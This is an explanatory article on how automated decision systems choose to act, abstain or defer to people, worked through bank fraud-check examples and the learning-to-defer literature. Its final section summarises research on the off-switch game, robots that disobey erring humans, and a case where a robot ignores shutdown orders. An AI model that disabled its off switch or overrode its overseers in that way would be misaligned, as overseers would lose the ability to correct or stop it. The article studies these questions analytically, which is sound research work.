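# Acting, abstaining or deferring to people in automated decision systems

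## What it means for an automated system to act, abstain or defer

An automated decision system is software that chooses or triggers an action about a case, such as a medical scan, a loan application, a social network post or a situation on the road. Some of these systems act on their best estimate every time, while others leave some cases undecided and pass them to a person. The second approach goes back to the character-reading machines of the 1950s, and researchers have since studied it in medical diagnosis, credit scoring, fraud detection and, more recently, language models.

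An automated decision system need not be AI or fully automated. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the category includes "a wide range of digital systems" of varying complexity. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, summarises the Canadian directive as applying to departments that automate administrative decisions fully or partially. A system that hands one case in twenty to a person is therefore still an automated decision system.

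### Three things a fraud check can do

A bank might use software to check card payments for fraud. The software estimates how likely it is that a thief is using the card, based on the amount, the shop, the location and the customer's habits. It can then approve the payment, block it, or send it to a fraud analyst.

Without the analyst, the system would have an optimise-and-act design, which always takes the action with the best expected score under its own model and objective. It might block a payment whenever the expected loss from fraud exceeds the expected loss from turning away a good customer. This accounts for uncertainty, because the calculation includes the probability of fraud. But the system treats a payment just over the threshold the same as one far over it, and the calculation is only as good as the probability and the two cost figures it uses. Most machine-learning models work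 this way by default. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe it as a drawback that the standard model always returns a prediction, even for an input quite unlike anything in its training data.

Abstention means the system declines to decide a case, regardless of who or what handles it next. Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons for abstaining. First, a case may be ambiguous. If honest and fraudulent payments look alike on every feature the bank records, for example, more training data will not separate them. Second, a case may be novel, such as a payment through a service that did not exist when the bank trained its model.

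Deferral is abstention in which a named person or team makes the decision instead. A system can abstain without deferring when no person is available to take the case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) studies systems that rank things, such as recommenders and clinical triage queues, where a low-confidence case often falls back to a default ranking. Similarly, a bank would be abstaining without deferring if it approved every small payment on which its model had no firm estimate.

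Escalation is deferral partway through a task, or deferral to someone more senior or better informed. An analyst who cannot make sense of a payment and calls the investigations team is escalating it.

Much of the technical literature calls abstention "rejection". In that usage, a rejected payment is one that the software did not classify, and the bank may well go on to approve it.

The case for involving people is that they and software have different strengths. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses online fraud detection as its running example, with thousands of purchases a day. The model processes most of them, and analysts see a small fraction, perhaps the hardest 5%. Software can handle the volume, while people can learn from a few examples and use information the model never received.

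### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Suppose the bank's system checks 10,000 payments in a day, acts on all of them, and gets 250 wrong, either by blocking an honest customer or by approving a thief. Of these errors, 155 are among the 500 payments on which the system is least certain, and the other 95 are among the remaining 9,500. The bank now sends the 500 least certain payments to its analysts.

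Coverage, the share of cases that the system decides itself, has fallen from 100% to 95%. Selective risk, the error rate on those cases, has fallen from 2.5% to 1%.

The 500 payments still need a decision, so this may not be a gain. If the analysts get 60 of them wrong, the day's total is 155 errors, down from 250. If they get 200 wrong, the total is 295, and the bank would have done better to let the software act. Coverage and selective risk are the same in both cases, because neither measure includes what happens to a payment after the system abstains.

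There is also a trade-off between coverage and selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to handle it: cap selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. A bank with a fixed number of analysts more or less has to use the second, because staffing limits how many cases it can hand over to them.

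The share of cases a system must leave unanswered to reach a lower error rate depends on the task. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of a standard set of small photographs. It could answer for 96% of the test images when the target error rate was 5%, and for about 79% when the target was 1%. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out that a system can trivially avoid all errors by never answering. They also prove that, for some common kinds of classifier, there are unfavourable data on which a guarantee of zero error forces the system to abstain on everything.

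The error rate is a crude measure when one outcome is rare. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, published in 2024, uses a million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. Only 1.1% of the synthetic applications are fraudulent, so a system that accepted every application would have an error rate of 1.1% but would stop no fraud. Selective risk therefore often means the average loss per case, where a missed fraud can count for more or less than a blocked legitimate application.

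Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the fraud check is well calibrated, it is right on about 90% of the payments for which it reports 90% confidence. If it is right on only 70% of them, it is overconfident. Overconfidence is common in modern neural networks, and Doku lists it among the field's established findings.

Whether poor calibration matters depends on how the bank picks the cases to hand over. The bank might use a deferral threshold, which is an estimated chance of error above which a case goes to a person. If the threshold is 15%, the overconfident system keeps payments for which it reports a 10% chance of error, even though the true figure is 30%. If the bank instead hands over the 500 least certain payments each day, only the order of the scores matters, and a badly calibrated system can still rank its cases sensibly. Geifman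 and El-Yaniv rely on this when they use a network's raw output scores as a measure of confidence, although other researchers had criticised reading those scores as probabilities.

### Approval of every output, and appeal afterwards

Two other arrangements also put a person next to an automated system, and people often confuse them with deferral.

In one arrangement, a person approves every output before it takes effect. Medicine has largely worked this way. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only a handful of machine-learning products for use without human supervision, all in low-risk settings, and expected clinicians to oversee every use of the rest. The paper proposes abstention as a middle way, in which the algorithm gives guidance on the easy cases and a clinician handles the difficult ones.

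Under section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person plays a meaningful part in making it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, uses the same test in its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the draft guidance, a person must look at each case before the decision applies to anyone and must be able to change the outcome, so spot checks are not enough.

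By that test, the 9,500 payments that the bank's software settles alone are solely automated decisions, regardless of how many analysts handle the other 500. (Whether a card payment is significant enough for the Act's safeguards to apply is a separate question.) Deferral saves human attention because nobody looks at most cases, so the 95 errors among those 9,500 payments go through unseen. Having a person approve every output would catch them only if that person really examined each case. The Act's test is less strict for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. On that wording, an opportunity that nobody uses would seem to be enough to keep a decision out of that category.

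The second arrangement is a right of appeal. The Act entitles people to information about a significant automated decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome. These rights all concern a decision the organisation has already taken. The person affected has to start the process, whereas in deferral the system starts it before anyone has decided. Appeals therefore reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices and objects to, so a bank will hear from an honest customer whose card fails but not from a fraudster whose account application succeeds.

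A bank can defer 500 payments, require a second signature on every account closure and also run a complaints desk. Each will catch errors that the others miss.

### What happens to the case meanwhile

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) observe in *Predict Responsibly* that a model's "pass" often leaves the case undecided, and someone must eventually decide every case. Abstaining is therefore not necessarily the cautious option.

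A case deferred to a person still has to be handled somehow until that person decides. If a bank holds a card payment while an analyst reviews it, the customer can't pay with the card, which for the moment has the same effect as a block. If the bank lets the payment through and reviews it later, it has approved the payment, and the analyst can at best try to get the money back. The fallback action is what happens to a case while it waits or if no answer comes, and the designer has chosen one even if nobody wrote it down.

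Delay cost is the harm caused by a decision arriving later than it could have. It varies widely between cases that look alike in the software's data. An hour's delay hardly matters for a transfer due next week, but ten minutes may be as bad as a refusal for someone buying petrol at night, far from home.

These costs are also easy to miss in the data. Leitão and colleagues discuss the problem of selective labels, where a bank can learn that a purchase was fraudulent only if it did not decline it. The same is presumably true of a payment that the bank held until the customer gave up. Neither fraud nor a sale follows, so the bank cannot tell from its records whether holding the payment was right.

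### From character recognition to learning to defer

The technical idea is almost seventy years old. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) applied statistical decision theory to machines that read characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting a character and a general relation between error and rejection rates. The rule compares the chance of error with a threshold that depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Chow's solutions assumed full knowledge of the underlying probabilities, which a designer rarely has. Engineers still built reject mechanisms, and *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) compared two of them on a system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

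El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" for this work in 2010 and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a system can achieve when it learns from a finite sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks. Their method lets a user choose an error rate, then finds a threshold that meets it with high probability.

These approaches give an abstention a fixed penalty or count it against coverage, without considering how well the person who receives the case will decide it. Madras and colleagues changed that with "learning to defer", which later authors usually date to 2018. Their system learns when to pass by comparing its own expected loss on a case with the loss of the decision-maker who would receive it. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, paired with a doctor who is even worse at it. A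 rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send those patients to the doctor, while learning to defer would leave them with the model. They also prove that the older approach is a special case, because the two objectives can be made to coincide if the receiver does equally well on every case. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to obtain.

Later work has widened the range of experts to which a system can defer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, considers a pool of experts, each with a cost, who may be specialists or larger, more expensive models. Some of this literature therefore uses the term "deferral" even when no person is involved.

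Formal accounts of deferral still largely leave out time. The formula that Madras and colleagues use counts the receiver's error plus, in one version, a fixed penalty for deferring, so an answer within ten seconds scores the same as one that takes days. Such accounts also leave out how much the receiver can review in a day. Leitão and colleagues object that existing methods would send every case to one analyst if that analyst were better than everybody else. Alves (2023) responds in *FiFAR* with a test set of 50 synthetic fraud analysts who can review only a limited number of cases, and calls such limits an often overlooked part of these systems.

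Any design that hands cases over to people raises two questions. The first is when this reduces harm compared with acting on the system's best estimate, and the second is when it only postpones a decision that somebody needed quickly. If all errors are equally harmful, the bank reduces harm by handing over those 500 payments only if the analysts get fewer than 155 of them wrong. The answer to the second question depends on what happened to the customers while the analysts were reviewing the payments.

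## How a system decides whether to act or hand over

Under most handover rules, the system compares the expected loss from acting now with the expected loss from passing the case to a person. The oldest rule assigns a fixed loss to handing over. Later rules calculate that loss from how often the person gets such cases wrong.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, a right decision carries none, and abstaining carries a fixed penalty c. If a fraud check estimates a 30% probability of fraud, its best guess is that the payment is legitimate. That guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, so acting on it has an expected penalty of 0.3. The system should abstain if c is below 0.3 and act if c is above it.

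More generally, if p is the probability of the most likely answer, acting has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system therefore does best to abstain whenever the chance of error, 1 − p, exceeds c. This is known as Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule in terms of p, so that the system abstains when p is 1 − c or less. The threshold c is how bad one abstention is relative to one error. If a bank thinks one error is as bad as 20 abstentions, c is 0.05 and the system should abstain when the chance of error exceeds 5%.

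When there are only two possible answers, the rule makes the system abstain over a middle range of probabilities. If c is 0.2, the system blocks payments with a fraud probability above 80%, approves those below 20%, and abstains in between. The range disappears once c reaches 0.5, because the more likely of two answers has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

The system only needs to determine which side of the threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. If c is 0.2, a fraud probability of 88% and one of 96% lead to the same decision. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to avoid estimating probabilities, because deep neural networks can give unreliable estimates. For a two-answer problem, they train one classifier that answers "fraud" only when the probability is above 80% and another that does so when it is above 20%. The system acts on their answer if they agree and abstains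 otherwise.

### When some errors cost more than others

Approving a thief's payment usually costs a bank more than blocking an honest customer's. Suppose a missed fraud costs 200, a wrongly blocked payment costs 20, and abstaining costs 4. If p is now the probability of fraud, the expected costs are:

- approve: 200p
- block: 20(1 − p)
- abstain: 4

Approving is cheapest when p is below 2%, blocking is cheapest above 80%, and abstaining is cheapest in between. The system needs 98% confidence to approve but only 80% to block, because a wrong approval costs ten times as much as a wrong block. An optimise-and-act design with the same costs would block every payment with p above about 9%. Abstaining saves the most at that threshold, where it costs 4 and approving and blocking each have an expected cost of about 18.

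If right decisions also cost something, the threshold changes slightly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for the case where all errors cost the same. It is how much more abstaining costs than being right, divided by how much more being wrong costs than being right.

Guan and colleagues point out that designers often don't know these costs. They instead cap the share of each class that the system may leave undecided. They tested this method on several datasets, including one on abalone in which about 8% of the examples belong to the class of interest. An older method, with a single 10% cap and equal error costs, left 30% of that rare class undecided. It correctly identified 46% of the class, compared with 78% for the method with separate caps. But the older method also reached 78% when they set the cost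 of missing a rare case at twice the cost of a false alarm. On this dataset, at least, a rough guess at the costs worked about as well as the new method.

### A reviewer who also makes mistakes

Chow's rule charges the same price for every abstention. When a fallible person receives the cases, the price should be the cost of the review plus the loss to expect from that person's own mistakes. The system should then hand a case over when

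machine's chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review + reviewer's chance of error × cost of an error.

Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $5, and the reviewer gets 4% of similar cases wrong. Handing a case over then has an expected cost of $5 + (4% × $100) = $9, so the system should hand over only when its own chance of error is above 9%. If the reviewer were always right, the threshold would be 5%.

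Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives a threshold equal to the reviewer's error rate plus the review cost divided by the error cost. If an error costs 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 9% to 4.5%. However costly errors become, it never falls below the reviewer's error rate of 4%, because below that the machine is more accurate than the reviewer.

The reviewer's error rate also varies from case to case. The following table applies the same costs to four payments.

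| Payment | Machine's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Expected cost if the machine decides | Expected cost if the reviewer decides | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 4% | 7 | 9 | Machine |
| B | 12% | 4% | 12 | 9 | Reviewer |
| C | 30% | 28% | 30 | 33 | Machine |
| D | 8% | 1% | 8 | 6 | Reviewer |

The machine should decide payment C, even though it is least certain about that one, because the reviewer finds it almost as hard and the review costs 5. Payment D should go to the reviewer, although the machine will probably get it right. A system that ranked the payments by its own uncertainty would hand over C first. With these costs, a handover is worthwhile only if the reviewer's error rate is more than five percentage points below the machine's, and the difference is often smaller than that on cases that are hard for both. The machine will still get payments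 like C wrong 30% of the time, so the bank may want to find someone better at them.

The reviewer's error rate in the formula has to be the rate on cases like the one being decided. An analyst might err on 4% of all payments but on 15% of those that are hard for the software. For the hard payments, the right threshold is 20%, and a bank that used the 4% rate would hand over too many. The bank can find the right error rate only by measuring the analyst's accuracy on deferred cases.

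Review costs also affect whether the bank gains by handing over its 500 least certain payments. If each review costs 5 and each error costs 100, the 500 reviews cost as much as 25 errors. The bank then gains only if its analysts make fewer than 130 errors, whereas with free reviews the limit would be 155.

People sometimes have information that the software lacks. An analyst can phone the customer, for example. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for this by giving the expert access to data that the classifier never sees. The expert may then outperform even the best possible classifier that uses only the recorded data. The system still has to predict from the recorded data alone when the extra information will help.

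Reviewers can also be biased. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty could defer more often on that group, for instance if the model was trained on data from few of its patients and is less certain about them.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

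In practice the error rates are unknown, so the system has to learn them. Mozannar and Sontag assume a set of past cases, each with its recorded features, the correct answer and the expert's answer. They use these cases to train a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or defer to the expert. If deferring carries no penalty and all errors count equally, the loss on a case is 1 if the answer used is wrong and 0 otherwise. Training aims to minimise the average loss.

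This loss is hard to minimize because it changes in jumps, and only when a decision changes. Modern training methods adjust a model's parameters in small steps, following whichever direction lowers the loss. A small step usually changes no decision, so the loss stays flat and there is no direction to follow. Finding the best combination by other means is computationally hard.

Researchers minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the true loss. Madras and colleagues used a network with one output for the prediction and another for the probability of passing the case on, and minimised the expected loss over keeping the case and passing it on. Mozannar and Sontag object that this loss can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data.

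Their own method treats "hand over" as one more class. A fraud classifier then has three outputs, for fraud, honest and hand over, which the network converts into positive shares that add up to 1. On each training case the loss is

−log(share of the correct answer) − log(share of "hand over"),

where the second term counts only if the expert was right. Since −log of a share is large when the share is near 0 and small when it is near 1, training raises the share of the correct answer on every case. It raises the share of "hand over" only on cases that the expert got right.

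With enough data and a flexible enough network, each share becomes proportional to a probability. Suppose a payment has a 70% chance of being fraud and a 30% chance of being honest, and the analyst would be right 90% of the time. The shares for "fraud", "honest" and "hand over" are then in the ratio 70:30:90, so the case goes to the analyst because "hand over" is largest. If the analyst would be right only 60% of the time, the ratio is 70:30:60 and the system blocks the payment itself. This matches the rule for a fallible reviewer when reviews are free, and Mozannar and Sontag note that a review cost is easy to add.

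The method needs only an extra output and a different loss function, so it fits into existing networks. A designer can also reduce the weight of the correct-answer term on cases the expert got right, which focuses the classifier's training on cases the expert got wrong.

### What a surrogate loss guarantees

Minimising a surrogate loss is useful only if it also minimises the true loss. The basic guarantee is Bayes-consistency. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, whenever the surrogate loss of a sequence of models approaches its lowest possible value, their true loss also approaches its own lowest value (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025). Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent.

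A reasonable-looking surrogate can lack this property. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a system that chooses an expert and also decides whether to buy extra information for that expert. In one of their examples, expert A has an expected loss of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, perhaps because the information is expensive. Expert B has an expected loss of 0.20 either way, so the best choice is expert A without the information.

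One natural surrogate multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of information. It scores expert A at 0.60 and expert B at 0.40, and picks B because the lower score wins. The 0.90 for expert A with the information raises A's score, even though the system would never acquire the information for that expert. More training data would not fix this, because the fault is in the surrogate.

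Bayes-consistency assumes a search over every possible function, but real systems search a restricted family, such as linear models or networks of a certain size. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Mozannar and others, who showed that earlier consistent surrogates can miss a good linear classifier and deferral rule even when some such pair makes no errors. A surrogate is "realizable H-consistent", where H stands for the family, if it always finds an error-free solution when the family contains one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong developed surrogates with this property for systems with several experts.

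A third kind of guarantee is a numerical bound on how far the true loss can be from its minimum, given how far the surrogate is from its own. Montreuil and colleagues give a bound of 2√(Cg) for the standard surrogate they analyse, where g is the surrogate's gap and C is the largest possible cost. If C is 1, a surrogate gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the true loss is within 0.2 of the best possible. To guarantee 0.02, the gap has to shrink a hundredfold, to 0.0001. Such a bound proves that better training eventually produces better decisions, but it is too loose for a hospital or a bank to predict how well its system will perform. Montreuil and colleagues also cite recent findings that consistent surrogates of the extra-class type can underfit, meaning that models trained with them fail to learn patterns in the data.

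### Training both parts together, or adding a rejector later

A designer can train the classifier and the rejector together, or add a rejector to an existing classifier. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where the choice matters a great deal. The cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The classifier can only separate answers with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups.

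If the designer first trains the classifier to reduce errors across both groups, it will probably end up with a line that suits neither, and adding a rejector afterwards can't correct that line. If the designer trains both parts together, the classifier can fit only the smaller group while the rejector sends the larger group to the expert, and the combined system then does as well as any system could.

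Mao reports that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri showed in 2016 that abstaining below a simple confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one.

The main argument for adding a rejector later is practical. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) note in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* that training a classifier can take hours or days, which may rule out retraining it just to add abstention. In their experiments on three image datasets, adding a rejector to a fixed classifier consistently beat the leading extra-class methods, while training the classifier and rejector together only matched them. But these experiments used a fixed penalty for abstaining, so there was no expert whose strengths the classifier could have adapted to.

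Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help more when limited data or model capacity prevents the classifier from learning everything. A large network that already handles both groups well has little to gain from specialising. However, a classifier that has learned to ignore the expert's cases will handle them poorly when the expert is away. As a partial remedy, Madras and colleagues mention stopping the deferral output's training signal from reaching the predictor, so that the predictor remains good on its own.

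### Several experts, fees and budgets

When there are several possible deciders, the system compares the expected cost of each. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form of this cost: a weight times the expert's error, plus a fee for consulting the expert.

Suppose again that an error costs 100, and that a junior analyst costs 3 per case and a senior analyst 10. On a difficult payment, the machine errs 20% of the time, the junior analyst 12% and the senior analyst 2%. Including the analysts' fees, the expected costs are 20, 15 and 12, so the payment should go to the senior analyst. On an easier payment with error rates of 8%, 4% and 1%, the expected costs are 8, 7 and 11, so the junior analyst should take it. Sending every uncertain case to the most accurate person would waste money on the easier payment.

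The same comparison can include extra information. In the system that Montreuil and colleagues study, a source is worth buying for an expert if it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than its fee, so it can be worth buying for one expert but not for another. An expert who would be a poor choice unaided can become the best choice once the system supplies the right information.

Budgets limit both training and daily use. Standard training methods need every expert's answer on every training case, which is expensive if the experts are specialists or large language models. DeSalvo and colleagues ask at most one expert about each training case. They choose the expert at random, then decide whether to ask based on how much the remaining candidate rules disagree. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries, and the reduction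 grew with the number of experts.

That budget limits what the designer spends before deployment, whereas a bank whose analysts can review only 500 payments a day faces a limit during operation. It should rank payments by how much each review would save. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, reviewing a payment on which the machine errs 40% of the time and the analyst 35% saves nothing, since 40 − 35 − 5 = 0. Reviewing a payment with error rates of 20% and 5% saves 10, so it should come first, even though the machine is more certain about it. Choosing the 500 reviews that save the most is equivalent to raising the price of a review until only 500 payments are worth sending. The bank could raise or lower that price, and with it the threshold, as the backlog grows or shrinks.

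### Experts whose skill changes

All these rules treat an expert's error rate as fixed for a given kind of case, but it can change as the expert tires. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

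If drift of this size raises the error rate of the reviewer in the earlier example from 4% at nine o'clock to 15% at noon, the threshold should rise from 9% to 20%. A system that kept the morning threshold would still hand over cases that the reviewer is now more likely than the machine to get wrong.

Mou and colleagues make the rejector depend on time and on whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on an image-sorting task with simulated experts modeled on the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy dropped most sharply, the system's overall accuracy rose from 90.4% with ordinary learning to defer to 93.7%. For the other two, it rose by about 2 points and 1 point. When the researchers replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

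They also simulated radiologists reading chest X-rays over a working week. The system's average score rose from 0.79 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they had deliberately exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital could be smaller.

Most of the improvement came from learning the expert's usual pattern over the day. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points in the image task. The feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, for example when their accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The system gets this feedback only on cases it hands over, so if it stops handing cases to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered.

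In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a system that learns while it works, as experts come and go and their reliability changes. After each case, the system learns only whether the decider it chose was right, so it sometimes tries a random option, which may be an expert who currently looks worse.

Dang and colleagues measure performance by regret, the system's total loss minus that of the best single rule chosen with hindsight. They prove that, under certain assumptions, expected regret grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds, so the bound on average regret per case falls tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold. That rate may be acceptable for a content platform with millions of posts, but a clinic with a few thousand patients a year would learn slowly. It would also send some patients to a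 decider chosen at random, which might be hard to justify.

### Handing over as one more action

In every version of the rule, the system calculates the expected loss from each available action (approving, blocking or handing over) and takes the action with the lowest. Because handing over is one of the options, a system with correct probabilities and losses would defer whenever deferral was worthwhile, without needing a separate principle of caution.

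The contrast between optimising and deferring therefore matters in two situations. One is when the system has no option to hand over. A fraud check that can only approve or block has to accept an expected loss of 18 units on some payments where abstaining would have meant a loss of 4. If the probabilities and losses are right, adding the option can't raise the expected loss, because the system can ignore it.

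In the other situation, the model is wrong, and adding the option to hand over may not help. Suppose the software working with the 9% threshold reviewer reports a 3% chance of error on a payment where the true chance is 40%. It keeps the payment, at an expected cost of 40 instead of 9. The faulty probability causes both the bad decision and the failure to hand it over. Small inaccuracies do much less damage. If the software reports 8% when the truth is 10%, it also keeps a payment that it should have handed over, but this raises the expected cost by only 1.

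A deferral rule that relies on the model's own probabilities protects well against errors in ambiguous cases, where the model is correctly uncertain, but offers little protection when the model is confidently wrong. Those cases need some other warning sign. Even perfect probabilities would not be enough if the loss the system minimises left out something people care about.

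## Deferring when the objective itself may be wrong

Suppose the bank has set its fraud check to minimise the total of fraud losses and lost sales. Neither figure includes the trouble caused to a customer whose card fails at a petrol station at night, so the software will block that payment whenever blocking it gives a lower expected total. Chow's rule does not prevent this, even if the software estimates the chance of fraud perfectly.

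An analyst who saw the payment might let it through, but the bank needs a way to tell when her veto is useful.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduce the problem to one decision. A robot, meaning any automated system, is considering an action that has value U to a person. Its task is to maximise that value, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

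- act at once, for a value of U
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it (value U) or switches the robot off (value 0)
- switch itself off, for a value of 0

The person knows U, and a rational person allows the action only if U is not negative. Proposing is therefore worth max(U, 0), whatever U turns out to be. Without the person, the robot can only act if the average value E[U] is positive and switch off otherwise. The gain from deferring is

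E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This gain is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either alternative. The gain is zero only when the robot can already rule out either a positive or a negative U.

The picture changes if the person makes mistakes. The table compares two actions, each worth either +10 or −20.

| Choice | +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with probability 0.4 | +10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 |
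|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 6 | 9 |
| Defer to an overseer who is wrong 20% of the time | 3.2 | 6.8 |

For the first action, the fallible overseer allows 80% of the good outcomes, which add 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8, and 20% of the bad ones, which subtract 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.6. That leaves 3.2, much better than acting or switching off. For the second action, deferring to the same overseer yields 6.8, slightly less than the 7 from acting at once. Deferring is the best choice for the first action if the overseer errs less than about 43% of the time, and for the second if the error rate is below about 18%.

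The type of mistake also matters. The overseer's errors on the second action lose 2.2 in total, 1.8 from vetoing good actions and 0.4 from allowing bad ones. An overseer who let through a fifth of the bad actions but never vetoed a good one would yield 8.6.

Deference works because the person's choice carries information about U. If the person flipped a coin, deferring would yield −1 for the first action and 3.5 for the second, both less than the robot could get without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

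They also derive a formula for the gain when the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² × (person's responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of a correction).

Responsiveness is how quickly, on average, the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. A correction is any choice the person makes that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections were random. The gain is therefore largest when the robot is very uncertain and the person responds strongly to U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

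In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The model assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were another source, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The model also assumes that the person knows enough to judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the robot has information the person lacks, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational.

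The original game also has no penalty for asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) turns it into a repeated choice between acting and asking, and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for each question and each review. In one of its examples, the system knows something the person doesn't about whether its proposal is good. If it asks only about doubtful proposals, the person can infer from the question that the proposal is doubtful. If it asks about all of them, the person can't tell the doubtful ones from the good ones, and must either let everything through, so the penalty for asking gains nothing, or block good proposals along with bad.

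### Obedience to people who make mistakes

People can give orders as well as veto actions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from the orders so far and acts on that estimate. If the second robot's model is right, it never does worse on average than the first, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. For example, a tired analyst may block a payment she would normally approve, and software that had learned her aims could correct the mistake.

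The robot gains this advantage only by disobeying. As its estimate improves, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. It eventually gains more when the person is more erratic, but it takes longer to learn because that person's orders are weaker evidence.

This is a serious objection to unconditional deference, but it depends on the robot's model including everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues tested this by simulating a person whose preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should prefer models with too many features to models with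 too few and, for now, err on the side of obedience.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, and checks whether each order would be the best choice under at least one set of preferences that its model allows. If too many orders fail the check, the model is probably incomplete and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and eventually made them no worse when none were. The test might reveal the petrol station problem if analysts kept approving payments that no weighting of fraud losses and lost sales could justify.

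### When the system misreads the person

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the trial period can fail. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, a system learns what to value from a person's behaviour.) Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial, the person always chooses the good one. The robot predicts this merged action correctly every time, so it passes the test, but it then carries out the bad action whenever it acts alone. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

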